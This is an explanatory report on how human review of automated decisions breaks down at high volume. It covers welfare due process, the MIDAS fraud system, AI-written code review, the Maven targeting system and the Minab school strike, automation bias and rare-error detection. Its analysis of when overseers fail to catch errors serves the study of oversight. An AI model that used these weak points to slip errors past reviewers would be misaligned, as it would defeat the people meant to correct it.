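# Why review procedures built for few decisions can fail when AI systems make thousands

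## What a review procedure does and the volume it assumes

Institutions that make consequential decisions about people, such as whether to pay a benefit, cover an operation or grant a loan, usually have some way of checking those decisions. An official rereads the file, a supervisor approves the outcome, an auditor pulls a sample, or the person affected appeals. Most of these procedures date from a time when people made the decisions, and made few enough that other people could review them.

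The administrative law judges who hear disability claims for the US Social Security Administration still work roughly in this way. A judge reads the claimant's medical records, hears testimony and issues a written decision with the help of a staff writer. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, a law review article, puts the average judge's output in 2013 at nearly 540 cases, or a little over two each working day. Suppose instead that software proposes outcomes for several thousand cases a day and one official must confirm or reject each of them. That official has only seconds for each case, compared with the judge's hours, even if the two have similar titles and sign similar forms.

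Two decisions a day is already a high volume for a Social Security judge. The same article lists Social Security among the agencies whose caseloads leave adjudicators minimal time per case, and it reports long-standing criticism of hasty and inconsistent decisions.

### The terms

In 1968, New York City's welfare department combined most of the usual kinds of check in one procedure, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) describes. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified for payments first talked to the recipient, then recommended termination to a unit supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, he sent the recipient a letter giving the reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record. After payments stopped, the recipient could ask for a "fair hearing" before an independent state officer and then go to court.

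This report uses four terms for cases where software takes the caseworker's place. A *recommendation* is an automated system's proposed outcome for one case, which a person may still accept or reject. A *decision* is the outcome that takes effect, whoever or whatever produced it. If nobody intervenes, the recommendation becomes the decision. A *review* is a person's examination of one recommendation or decision against the evidence in the case. Reading the proposed outcome and finding it plausible does not count. A *sign-off* is a named person's recorded approval that lets a recommendation take effect. The New York supervisor's agreement was a sign-off, whether or not it was based on a review.

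A *sampling audit* is a review of a chosen fraction of decisions to judge the quality of all of them. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals ran such a program for nearly 15 years, in which, according to *Quality review of mass adjudication*, staff attorneys checked a random 5–10% of draft opinions. An *appeal* is a re-examination that happens only if the affected person asks for it, so the higher official's look at the record and the fair hearing were both appeals. *How AI Can Learn From the Law* proposes that an algorithm make the initial judgment and human experts come in only on appeal. People would then review a small number of cases, selected by the complainants.

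### Four jobs under one name

Institutions expect review to catch errors, identify who is responsible for an outcome, give the affected person a remedy, and correct the process that made the error, but they seldom say which of these they have in mind. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated decision, including correcting mistakes, giving reasons, carrying liability and slowing the process down. It finds that policymakers rarely specify a role, so nobody can tell whether adding the person has worked. In 1978, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw and his colleagues made a comparable list for court review of disability decisions, which *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* revisits. The four purposes above are broader categories than those in either list, but they are specific enough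 to show how a procedure can keep serving one purpose while failing at another.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, for example, used a system called MIDAS to find fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. The system flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, charged them with fraud, and began to take the wages and tax refunds of those who did not answer. Crootof and colleagues cite a later audit that found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong. The reviewers may not explain all of the improvement, since the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but nearly half of the reviewed findings were wrong even though an official had taken part in each one and could in principle answer for it.

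Crootof and colleagues argue that an official may fairly be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies how human-in-the-loop arrangements fail, adds that the failures are often outside the human's control and warns against legal "scapegoating". High volume removes the time first, and it can do so without changing the official's formal powers.

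An inquiry can also name a responsible person and leave the cause of the error in place. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system let steering control pass from one station to another without the helmsmen noticing. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then set aside almost $500 million to fit its destroyers with a revised version of that system. The Navy later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical controls, but that decision came from surveys of the fleet.

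Similarly, a person can get a remedy without anyone establishing whether the original decision was wrong. Juan DeJesus, one of the people who sued in *Goldberg*, lost his payments because he refused drug counselling, though he said he did not use drugs. The city restored the money the day after he filed his complaint, but the U.S. Supreme Court observed that nothing in the record showed that anyone had settled the factual dispute.

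Simon (1990), in *The Rule of Law and the Two Realms of Welfare Administration*, describes this as close to normal in US welfare offices in the two decades after the ruling. Claimants who reached a hearing had a good chance of winning. But agencies kept hearing officers in separate units and taught front-line workers not to treat a reversal as a precedent for similar cases. After a claimant won because the office had misread a rule, the office could misread it again for the next applicant. Simon's description is general and gives no count of agencies, so it is hard to say how common the practice was.

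Federal courts review only about 3% of the decisions that Social Security judges make, far too few to correct most mistakes. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* argues that this review is still useful because federal judges who regularly hear appeals can notice a recurring fault, such as a misleading guidance document, and press the agency to fix it. The article concedes that some courts do this unevenly.

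### *Goldberg v. Kelly* and its premise

The twenty New York plaintiffs objected that the city could stop their payments before anyone had heard them in person. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed. It reasoned that a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for the later hearing, and that this outweighed the state's interest in saving money and staff time. The Constitution's guarantee of due process therefore required a hearing before payments stopped. The recipient must receive notice with reasons, must be able to speak and question adverse witnesses, and may bring a lawyer. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the original decision, and must give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing.

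This procedure resembles a trial, although the justices did not require a full one. They gave the hearing "one function only", which was to protect the recipient against an erroneous termination. Of the four jobs, this is catching errors, but the procedure also gives the individual a remedy because payments continue in the meantime.

The model spread well beyond New York's welfare offices. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that *Goldberg* and the cases after it imposed a judicial style of decision-making on much of American administration. According to the paper, the premise was that agencies would decide more cases correctly if individuals had the kind of procedural rights they would have in court. Federal agencies now adjudicate more cases than all the regular federal courts combined, but the paper says mass adjudication has struggled to reach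 an adequate level of accuracy, to the point of crisis in much of the administrative state. Mashaw doubted the premise soon after the ruling, arguing that agencies needed quality control as well as hearings.

The Court soon limited the hearing requirement. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it declined to require a hearing before disability payments stop. According to FindLaw's summary, the Court reasoned that those benefits do not depend on financial need and that the existing process of doctors' reports and questionnaires gave enough protection. The Court now weighed the individual's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost. *The New Due Process*, by Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, notes that this test still governs. Judges applying it can count an agency's workload as a reason against requiring more procedure, but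 the procedure they grant or withhold is still mostly for one claimant at a time.

### What the model takes for granted

A *Goldberg* hearing takes time for each case, which the U.S. Supreme Court recognized as a problem. The Court cited the "very burdensome caseloads" of some departments as a reason to keep the hearing simple, and Justice Black, dissenting, pointed to more than nine million people on public assistance. New York was supposed to hold its fair hearings within ten working days of a request and decide within another twelve, but it emerged at oral argument that the state did not meet those deadlines. The majority trusted that prompt procedures and "skillful use of personnel and facilities" would offset much of the cost. It may have helped that most people accepted a termination without challenge, as the city's side argued. The number of hearings then depends on the number of objections,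 which can be far smaller than the number of decisions.

A review procedure also needs access to the evidence. When a caseworker has gathered the facts, the recipient can dispute the file and question the caseworker. Software makes this harder. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, in ways that the public and the courts cannot review. The Volokh Conspiracy's *System Errors and Due Process* describes a criminal law example, the Forensic Statistical Tool, which New York's medical examiner used to interpret mixed DNA samples. The government refused to disclose the code until a federal judge ordered it to. Outside experts then found serious flaws, and the office stopped using the program. Questioning the analyst who had run the program would probably not have exposed the flaws.

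Another assumption is that *errors differ from case to case*. The disputes in *Goldberg* were about wrong facts, or about rules that officials had misapplied "to the facts of particular cases". One plaintiff, Altagracia Guzman, faced losing her payments for failing to help the city sue her estranged husband, and she argued that the policy did not apply to her circumstances. A hearing suits that sort of dispute well, because the person in the room knows things about her own life that the department does not. It is poorly suited to finding a fault that has affected everyone on a list. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that judges mostly handle cases one at a time and do not normally act as systems administrators.

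Finally, the model requires *an affected person who is able to complain*. The justices also recognized this difficulty, citing a law review article's claim that few people who depend on welfare are secure, informed and persistent enough to appeal. They insisted on spoken hearings partly because many recipients could not write an effective statement, but they still left it to recipients to request a hearing. Simon compares this with *Schweiker v. Hansen*, a 1981 Supreme Court case in which a Social Security representative wrongly told a woman that she did not qualify for a benefit. She went home without applying and learned of the mistake more than a year later. She had no refusal to appeal, and the Court let the agency keep the money for the lost months. Marcus and colleagues find a similar gap in state courts today, where tenants and debtors have notice, a hearing and a right of appeal on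 paper, but millions of them cannot use any of these. Their evidence comes from civil litigation rather than benefits offices, but people dealing with benefits offices probably face the same difficulty.

### The example agency

How much it matters when these assumptions fail depends on how many cases arrive, how many are wrong, and how long a proper review takes. To illustrate this, the report uses a fictional benefits office where an automated system recommends each day whether to continue, reduce or stop recipients' payments. The office's figures are also invented, and later sections use the same ones.

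| The example agency, per working day | |
|---|---|
| Recommendations | 5,000 |
| Wrong recommendations (2%) | 100 |
| Reviewers | 10 |
| Working hours for review, each | 6 |
| Reviewing time in all | 3,600 minutes |
| Time for one proper review | 12 minutes |

In a proper review here, the reviewer opens the file, compares the evidence with the recommendation and forms her own view. Twelve minutes is quick for that, and far less than the hours a Social Security judge has. A system that is right 98% of the time is also far better than Michigan's was, so the figures are not biased against automation. They are unrealistic mainly because they specify how many of the day's recommendations are wrong. A real office could only estimate that number, and its reviewers would not know in advance which hundred to look for.

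## Review capacity: when cases arrive faster than people can read them

The example agency's ten reviewers have 3,600 minutes a day between them. At 12 minutes a case, they can properly review 300 of the 5,000 recommendations, or 6%. If they tried to read all 5,000, they would have 43 seconds for each. The agency would need about 167 reviewers to review them all properly.

The agency's review capacity is the number of cases its reviewers can examine properly in a given time. That number is 300 a day, but the software produces 5,000. Unless the agency hires far more reviewers or limits the number of recommendations, it must let the extra cases wait, have reviewers spend less time on each case, or let some recommendations take effect unread.

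If the extra cases wait, the backlog grows by 4,700 every working day. After twenty days it stands at 94,000, and the ten reviewers would need another 313 working days to clear it even if the software produced no more cases. Who suffers from the wait depends on whether payments continue during it. *Goldberg* required New York to keep paying until the hearing, so a slow hearing cost the city money. If the example agency stops a payment before reviewing the case, the recipient goes without the money during the wait.

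If the reviewers speed up instead, they avoid a backlog but hardly review the cases. In 43 seconds, a reviewer can read the proposed outcome and perhaps a short summary, but she can't open the file and compare the evidence with the recommendation. She would still sign off on every case, so the agency's records would look complete.

If the reviewers keep spending 12 minutes on each case, they can review 300 cases a day, and the rest take effect unread. A random 300 would include about six of the day's 100 wrong recommendations. The other 94 or so would go through, along with any of the six that the reviewers missed. The agency could catch more errors by choosing which 300 to review, but it would need a way to predict which recommendations are likely to be wrong.

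*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures when AI agents deal with one another.

### Why queues form before capacity runs out

Even if the agency cut the inflow to exactly 300 cases a day, the number its reviewers can handle, they would probably still fall behind.

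The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer who takes cases in the order they come. Cases arrive at random moments, at an average rate λ. While she has work, she finishes cases at an average rate μ, and some take much longer than others. Her load is ρ = λ/μ. As long as ρ is below 1, it is the share of time she is busy, and the average number of cases in the system, including the one on her desk, is ρ/(1−ρ).

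The formula follows from the fact that, over a long period, the number of cases must rise from *n* to *n*+1 about as often as it falls back. If pₙ is the share of time with *n* cases in the system, the rises happen at rate λpₙ and the falls at rate μpₙ₊₁. Setting the two equal gives pₙ₊₁ = ρpₙ, so having *n*+1 cases is ρ times as common as having *n*. The shares must add up to 1, so pₙ = (1−ρ)ρⁿ, and the average number of cases in the system is ρ/(1−ρ).

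| Load | Average cases in the system | Average working time from arrival to finished review, at 12 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 24 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 1 hour |
| 95% | 19 | 4 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 20 hours |

Delays rise steeply because the reviewer can't save idle time for later. If she has nothing to read for an hour in the morning, she can't use that hour on cases that arrive in the afternoon. At 80% load she has enough spare time to catch up after a busy spell, but at 99% she has so little that one bad day can leave a queue that lasts for weeks. Raising her load from 80% to 95% would give her about 19% more work, but the average case would take four times as long from arrival to decision. A manager who sees only that she is idle for a fifth of the day might reasonably think she could take more cases.

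Real offices differ from this model in ways that mostly help. If every review took exactly 12 minutes, the queue at heavy load would be about half as long. If ten reviewers shared one queue, each case would wait about a tenth as long as it would for one equally busy reviewer. If the software delivered exactly 300 identical cases every morning, no backlog would build up. But as long as arrivals or review times vary, the wait climbs steeply as the load approaches 100%, and at 100% it has no stable average. The example agency's load is about 1,667%, so its backlog grows every day.

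### Clearing a backlog by shortening review

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Justice Department, hears appeals of immigration judges' decisions, including deportation orders. By 2002 it had a backlog of more than 55,000 cases. Three-member panels had traditionally decided its appeals, although a 1999 rule let one member decide some alone.

In August 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft issued a rule that made decisions by a single Board member the norm. It allowed that member to affirm the immigration judge's ruling without writing an opinion in many more cases. The rule also set deadlines, told the Board to accept an immigration judge's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong, and cut the Board from 23 authorized positions to 11.

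The Board was deciding more than 40,000 cases a year in this period. That is at least 3,600 for each of its eleven members, or about 15 every working day, compared with about two for a Social Security judge. Staff attorneys prepared drafts, so the members did not do all the reading themselves. But at 15 cases a day, a member had about half an hour for each appeal, and an asylum case can include a long hearing transcript and evidence about conditions in another country.

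The backlog shrank, but challenges to Board decisions in the federal courts of appeals rose from fewer than 2,000 in 2001 to more than 12,000 in 2005. The Board's output grew much less, so a larger share of the people who lost must have gone to court. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Judge Richard Posner reported that his court had reversed the Board, at least in part, in 40% of the 136 petitions it had decided on the merits over the previous year.

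That 40% is not the Board's error rate, because people and their lawyers choose which decisions to challenge, and Posner's figure covers only one court. Some people may also have gone to court mainly because a pending case could delay their deportation. The figures are consistent with shorter reviews letting more mistakes through, but they don't prove it. They are better evidence that the Board had passed part of its workload to judges who work more slowly and cost more per case.

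### A company that doubled its output

Evidence from software development suggests the opposite. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year. The officer chose merged pull requests as the measure of productivity. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the product.

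The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

The doubling did no visible damage on the available measures, which suggests that review had not been holding back a large amount of bad code. The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers had to fix bugs soon after AI-written changes no more often than their general level of activity would predict. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, which He and colleagues treat as a minor drift.

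But human review did not keep up. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company responded in all the ways open to the example agency. Changes waited longer during 2025, until the slowest tenth took about 66 hours or more from first commit to merge or closure. Reviews became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer gave about twice as many approvals without comment. More changes also skipped human review. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

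Overall waiting times improved in 2026, mainly because fewer changes joined the slow queue. Changes that got a substantive human review still took longer than before the surge.

Other software projects show some of the same decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organizations and found that human review tends to fall as signs of automation increase. Throughout the period, about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use received a human review. The rate for those with traceable AI use was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Review declined more sharply among the "fleet operators", a highly automated group, but only about half of their work got a human review even before agentic coding tools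 came into use. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review.

He and colleagues therefore found that a company gave up a good part of its human review without any obvious harm, not that its reviewers coped with twice the work. This is arguably a stronger challenge to the value of review.

### What flat revert rates show

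Developers revert a change when they notice a fault they think is serious enough to justify undoing all of it. If human reviewers had been stopping many such faults, and nothing had taken over that work, reverts should have become more common as human review declined. The flat revert rate is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim, but it doesn't show why quality held up. AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, people may never have caught much, or the AI tools may have written better code than the developers had.

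The rate also excludes faults that nobody undoes. Developers often fix a bug and leave the original change in place. Bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether these fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. A security hole may also go unnoticed for years, and code that few people understand may cause problems only when someone has to change it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability.

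The number of errors can also grow when the error rate falls or stays the same. Reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times in the same comparison, even though they made up a smaller share of a larger total. The difference would matter more in the example agency. If it had once handled 300 cases a day with 2% of them wrong, and then grew to 5,000 a day with the same error rate, it could truthfully report that accuracy had not changed, even though wrong recommendations had risen from six a day to 100.

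A revert also takes less effort than most ways of correcting a decision. The developers who use the code see the fault, have a record of the change and can restore the previous version. In a benefits office, the recipient is usually the one who notices a mistake, and she has to persuade the office to reopen the case, so a flat rate of corrections there would be weaker evidence that the decisions were right.

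### Targeting in the Iran war

A missile strike can't be reversed, so review has to happen beforehand to protect the people a mistaken strike would kill. An appeal or audit afterward can't help them, though an audit may improve later decisions.

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026, and planned much of it with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. CSIS also cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023–2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as one of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

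In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, AI models mark possible targets in video or satellite images. A user selects one, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. People are supposed to validate the AI's labels.

A proposed target also goes through a longer series of checks. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the newspaper, reports that these have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven now sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. The military has not published how long each person spent on a target in Iran. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people worked at the same time and planners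 had drawn up lists in advance, so a single review could have taken much longer.

The people in these roles may have had too little time to question what they approved. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalize targets. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare target lists, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

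Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the founding director of the Pentagon's Maven project, said in March 2026 that before tools like Maven's existed, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analyzing it. If he is right, software that did all the collecting would let the same staff handle about 33 times as many targets and still spend as long analyzing each one. The tenfold increase that CSIS reports would then be possible without reducing the analysis time per target.

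The exercise figures are harder to reconcile with Cukor's. A cell that does the same work with a hundredth of the staff has about 1% of the old working time for each target. Even if the software does all the collecting, that is only a third of the 3% that analysts supposedly spent on analysis. The comparison is loose because the percentage is rough, an exercise differs from a war, and many of the 2,000 may have had other duties. The software also does some of the analysis, which could reduce the time a person needs. But Cukor's 97% can't by itself show that analysts kept their time for judgment, especially since the work that Maven compressed before the Iran war included assessing how targets fitted the operation's objectives. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigor, but its evidence covers output and staffing and doesn't include error rates.

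On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown separating walls by 2017, and a soccer pitch and playground markings in 2018. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

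The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Officials involved in it told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from several smaller failures, including the outdated intelligence, the compressed schedule, staff cuts and some personnel relying too much on AI. Some of them expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. It also cites the US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, as saying that humans kept the final authority over targets.

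UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes a White House spokeswoman who dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's record and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold the Pentagon's findings until after the elections at the earliest. Until the report comes out, the claim that AI contributed is based on unnamed officials' accounts.

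The staff cuts reduced the Pentagon's capacity to review targets. It had built teams to prevent civilian harm, whose work included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target and looking for safer ways to strike it. Their review was optional but had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams, and the one at Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, was cut from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. It is unclear whether such a review would have caught the mistake. But even if the commanders had asked, one person could not have seriously examined 1,000 targets in the time available.

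Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has caught some anomalies. Software can run that check on every target without using analysts' time, but someone still needs time to investigate what it flags.

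## Attention: how often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

A reviewer who has time to look at a case may still miss a wrong recommendation. Her *detection rate* is the share of the wrong recommendations she reviews that she identifies as wrong. Her *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct recommendations that she stops. Both rates are needed to judge her work, because she could catch every error by stopping every case. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an ideal monitor who intervenes when the algorithm is wrong and not when it is right. Such a monitor would have a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero.

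Suppose the example agency's ten reviewers glance at all 5,000 recommendations, catch 15% of the wrong ones and mistakenly stop 3% of the correct ones. Their day would look like this:

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Correct recommendation | 147 | 4,753 | 4,900 |

Only 15 of the 162 cases the reviewers stopped, or about 9%, had a wrong recommendation. A manager who checked those cases would conclude that the software is usually right when the reviewers disagree with it, and might tell the reviewers to object less.

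The detection rate and the false-alarm rate tend to rise and fall together. In signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgments, a reviewer stops every case that looks suspicious to her beyond some threshold. Wrong cases look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Her *sensitivity*, written d′, measures how far apart the groups are. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For a detection rate of 15% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, d′ = −1.04 + 1.88 = 0.84.

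A reviewer with the same sensitivity could catch about half of the wrong recommendations by objecting on less evidence, but she would then also stop 20% of the correct ones, or 980 a day. A reviewer may have a low detection rate because she can't tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, in which case she needs more time or better information. She may also have one because she requires a lot of evidence before she objects, and an instruction might change that.

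Reviewers miss errors because they trust the software, because errors are rare, or because they have answered too many prompts. These causes often occur together.

### Trusting the software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without weighing contrary evidence. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask.

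How often reviewers follow wrong advice depends a good deal on who they are. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. When the task was easy and the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The estimates adjust for factors including age, sex, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds.

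The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) provides a stronger argument against general pessimism about reviewers. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online crowdworkers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing tasks similar to their real work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none.

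That is reassuring for a doctor with time to think, but less so for a benefits official with 43 seconds, who has expert knowledge but, like a crowdworker, has a reason to hurry. Accepting a recommendation may also take one click, while rejecting it means opening the file and writing a reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

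Reviewers can also fail without trusting the software much. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

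The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more money in the experiment by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behavior as algorithm aversion (reluctance to take an algorithm's advice) rather than automation bias.

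But the generic AI still influenced them. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favored women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became discrimination against women with the generic AI. The professionals often overrode the AI, but their overrides didn't remove its discrimination. Similarly, a reviewer at the example agency who stopped 30% of wrong recommendations and 30% of correct ones would override the AI often but have a sensitivity of zero.

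The experiment does not measure how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations, because the generic AI's advice was discriminatory rather than inaccurate. The generic AI's model predicted applicants' performance slightly better than the fair AI's did. Participants also had only a few euros at stake and made twelve choices, too few to tire anyone. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, which seems a fair reading. A University of Washington experiment found behavior closer to automation bias. People choosing three of five candidates to interview tended to reproduce the racial bias in the AI's suggestions, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

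### Looking for something rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when no software is advising them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the classic experiment, in which people searched cluttered, overlapping photographs for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also took less time to decide that a picture had none.

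Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts at work miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. Even with these added cases, only about 1% of the women in the workload had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

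Rarity was not the only difference between the two settings, since the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful, because no patient's treatment depended on their answers. That is plausible, but people can also try harder when they know someone is testing them.

When errors are rare, a reviewer can sensibly set a high threshold for stopping a case. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should stop a case only if it is more likely to be wrong than correct. If half of the cases are wrong, any evidence that points toward an error is enough. If 2% are wrong, as at the example agency, the evidence must be at least 49 times as likely to appear in a wrong case as in a correct one. If missing an error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the evidence needs to be only 4.9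 times as likely. A reviewer who treats the two mistakes as equally bad will therefore let through many cases the agency would want her to stop.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose sharply, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The shift was no smaller for professionals than for novices. Small studies reported the largest shifts, so the published literature may exaggerate the effect.

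In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people who searched for rare or common targets, and they attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious therefore won't help much if they have stopped paying attention.

It is uncertain how well these findings transfer to a benefits office, where a reviewer compares documents rather than looking for a shape in a picture. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, and in some related tasks the effect appeared only with such feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count borderline items as targets when clear ones became rare. Benefits reviewers seldom learn quickly whether they were right,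 so the effect may be weaker for them. But radiologists don't usually learn at once that they have missed a cancer either, and Evans and colleagues still found a large difference.

Reviewers also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of error when it is rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from millions of searches for illegal items in a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A benefits reviewer might similarly become good at spotting a common mistake, such as an outdated address, but miss one she has never seen.

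### Why better software can leave harder errors

These results suggest reviewers could become worse at catching errors as the software improves. Suppose the example agency's software improved until only 10 of its 5,000 daily recommendations were wrong. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, reviewers would catch 1.5 errors a day and stop about 150 correct recommendations. Only about 1% of their objections would be right, so they would have good reason to object less. The agency would probably also have fixed the obvious faults first, leaving errors that are harder to see.

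Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that, in his own research, people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers. When such a system later gave incorrect guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors.

The people the agency serves would still be better off with the more accurate software, because at most 10 wrong recommendations a day would take effect, compared with 85 before. But the agency could no longer count on its reviewers to catch many of the remaining errors, which matters most if the software suddenly gets worse.

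### Too many prompts

Hospitals have long dealt with alert fatigue, the tendency to give each warning less thought as warnings pile up. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn that it interacts with another drug the patient takes, and the doctor can heed the warning or override it. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a recent review, cites override rates for drug-interaction alerts ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

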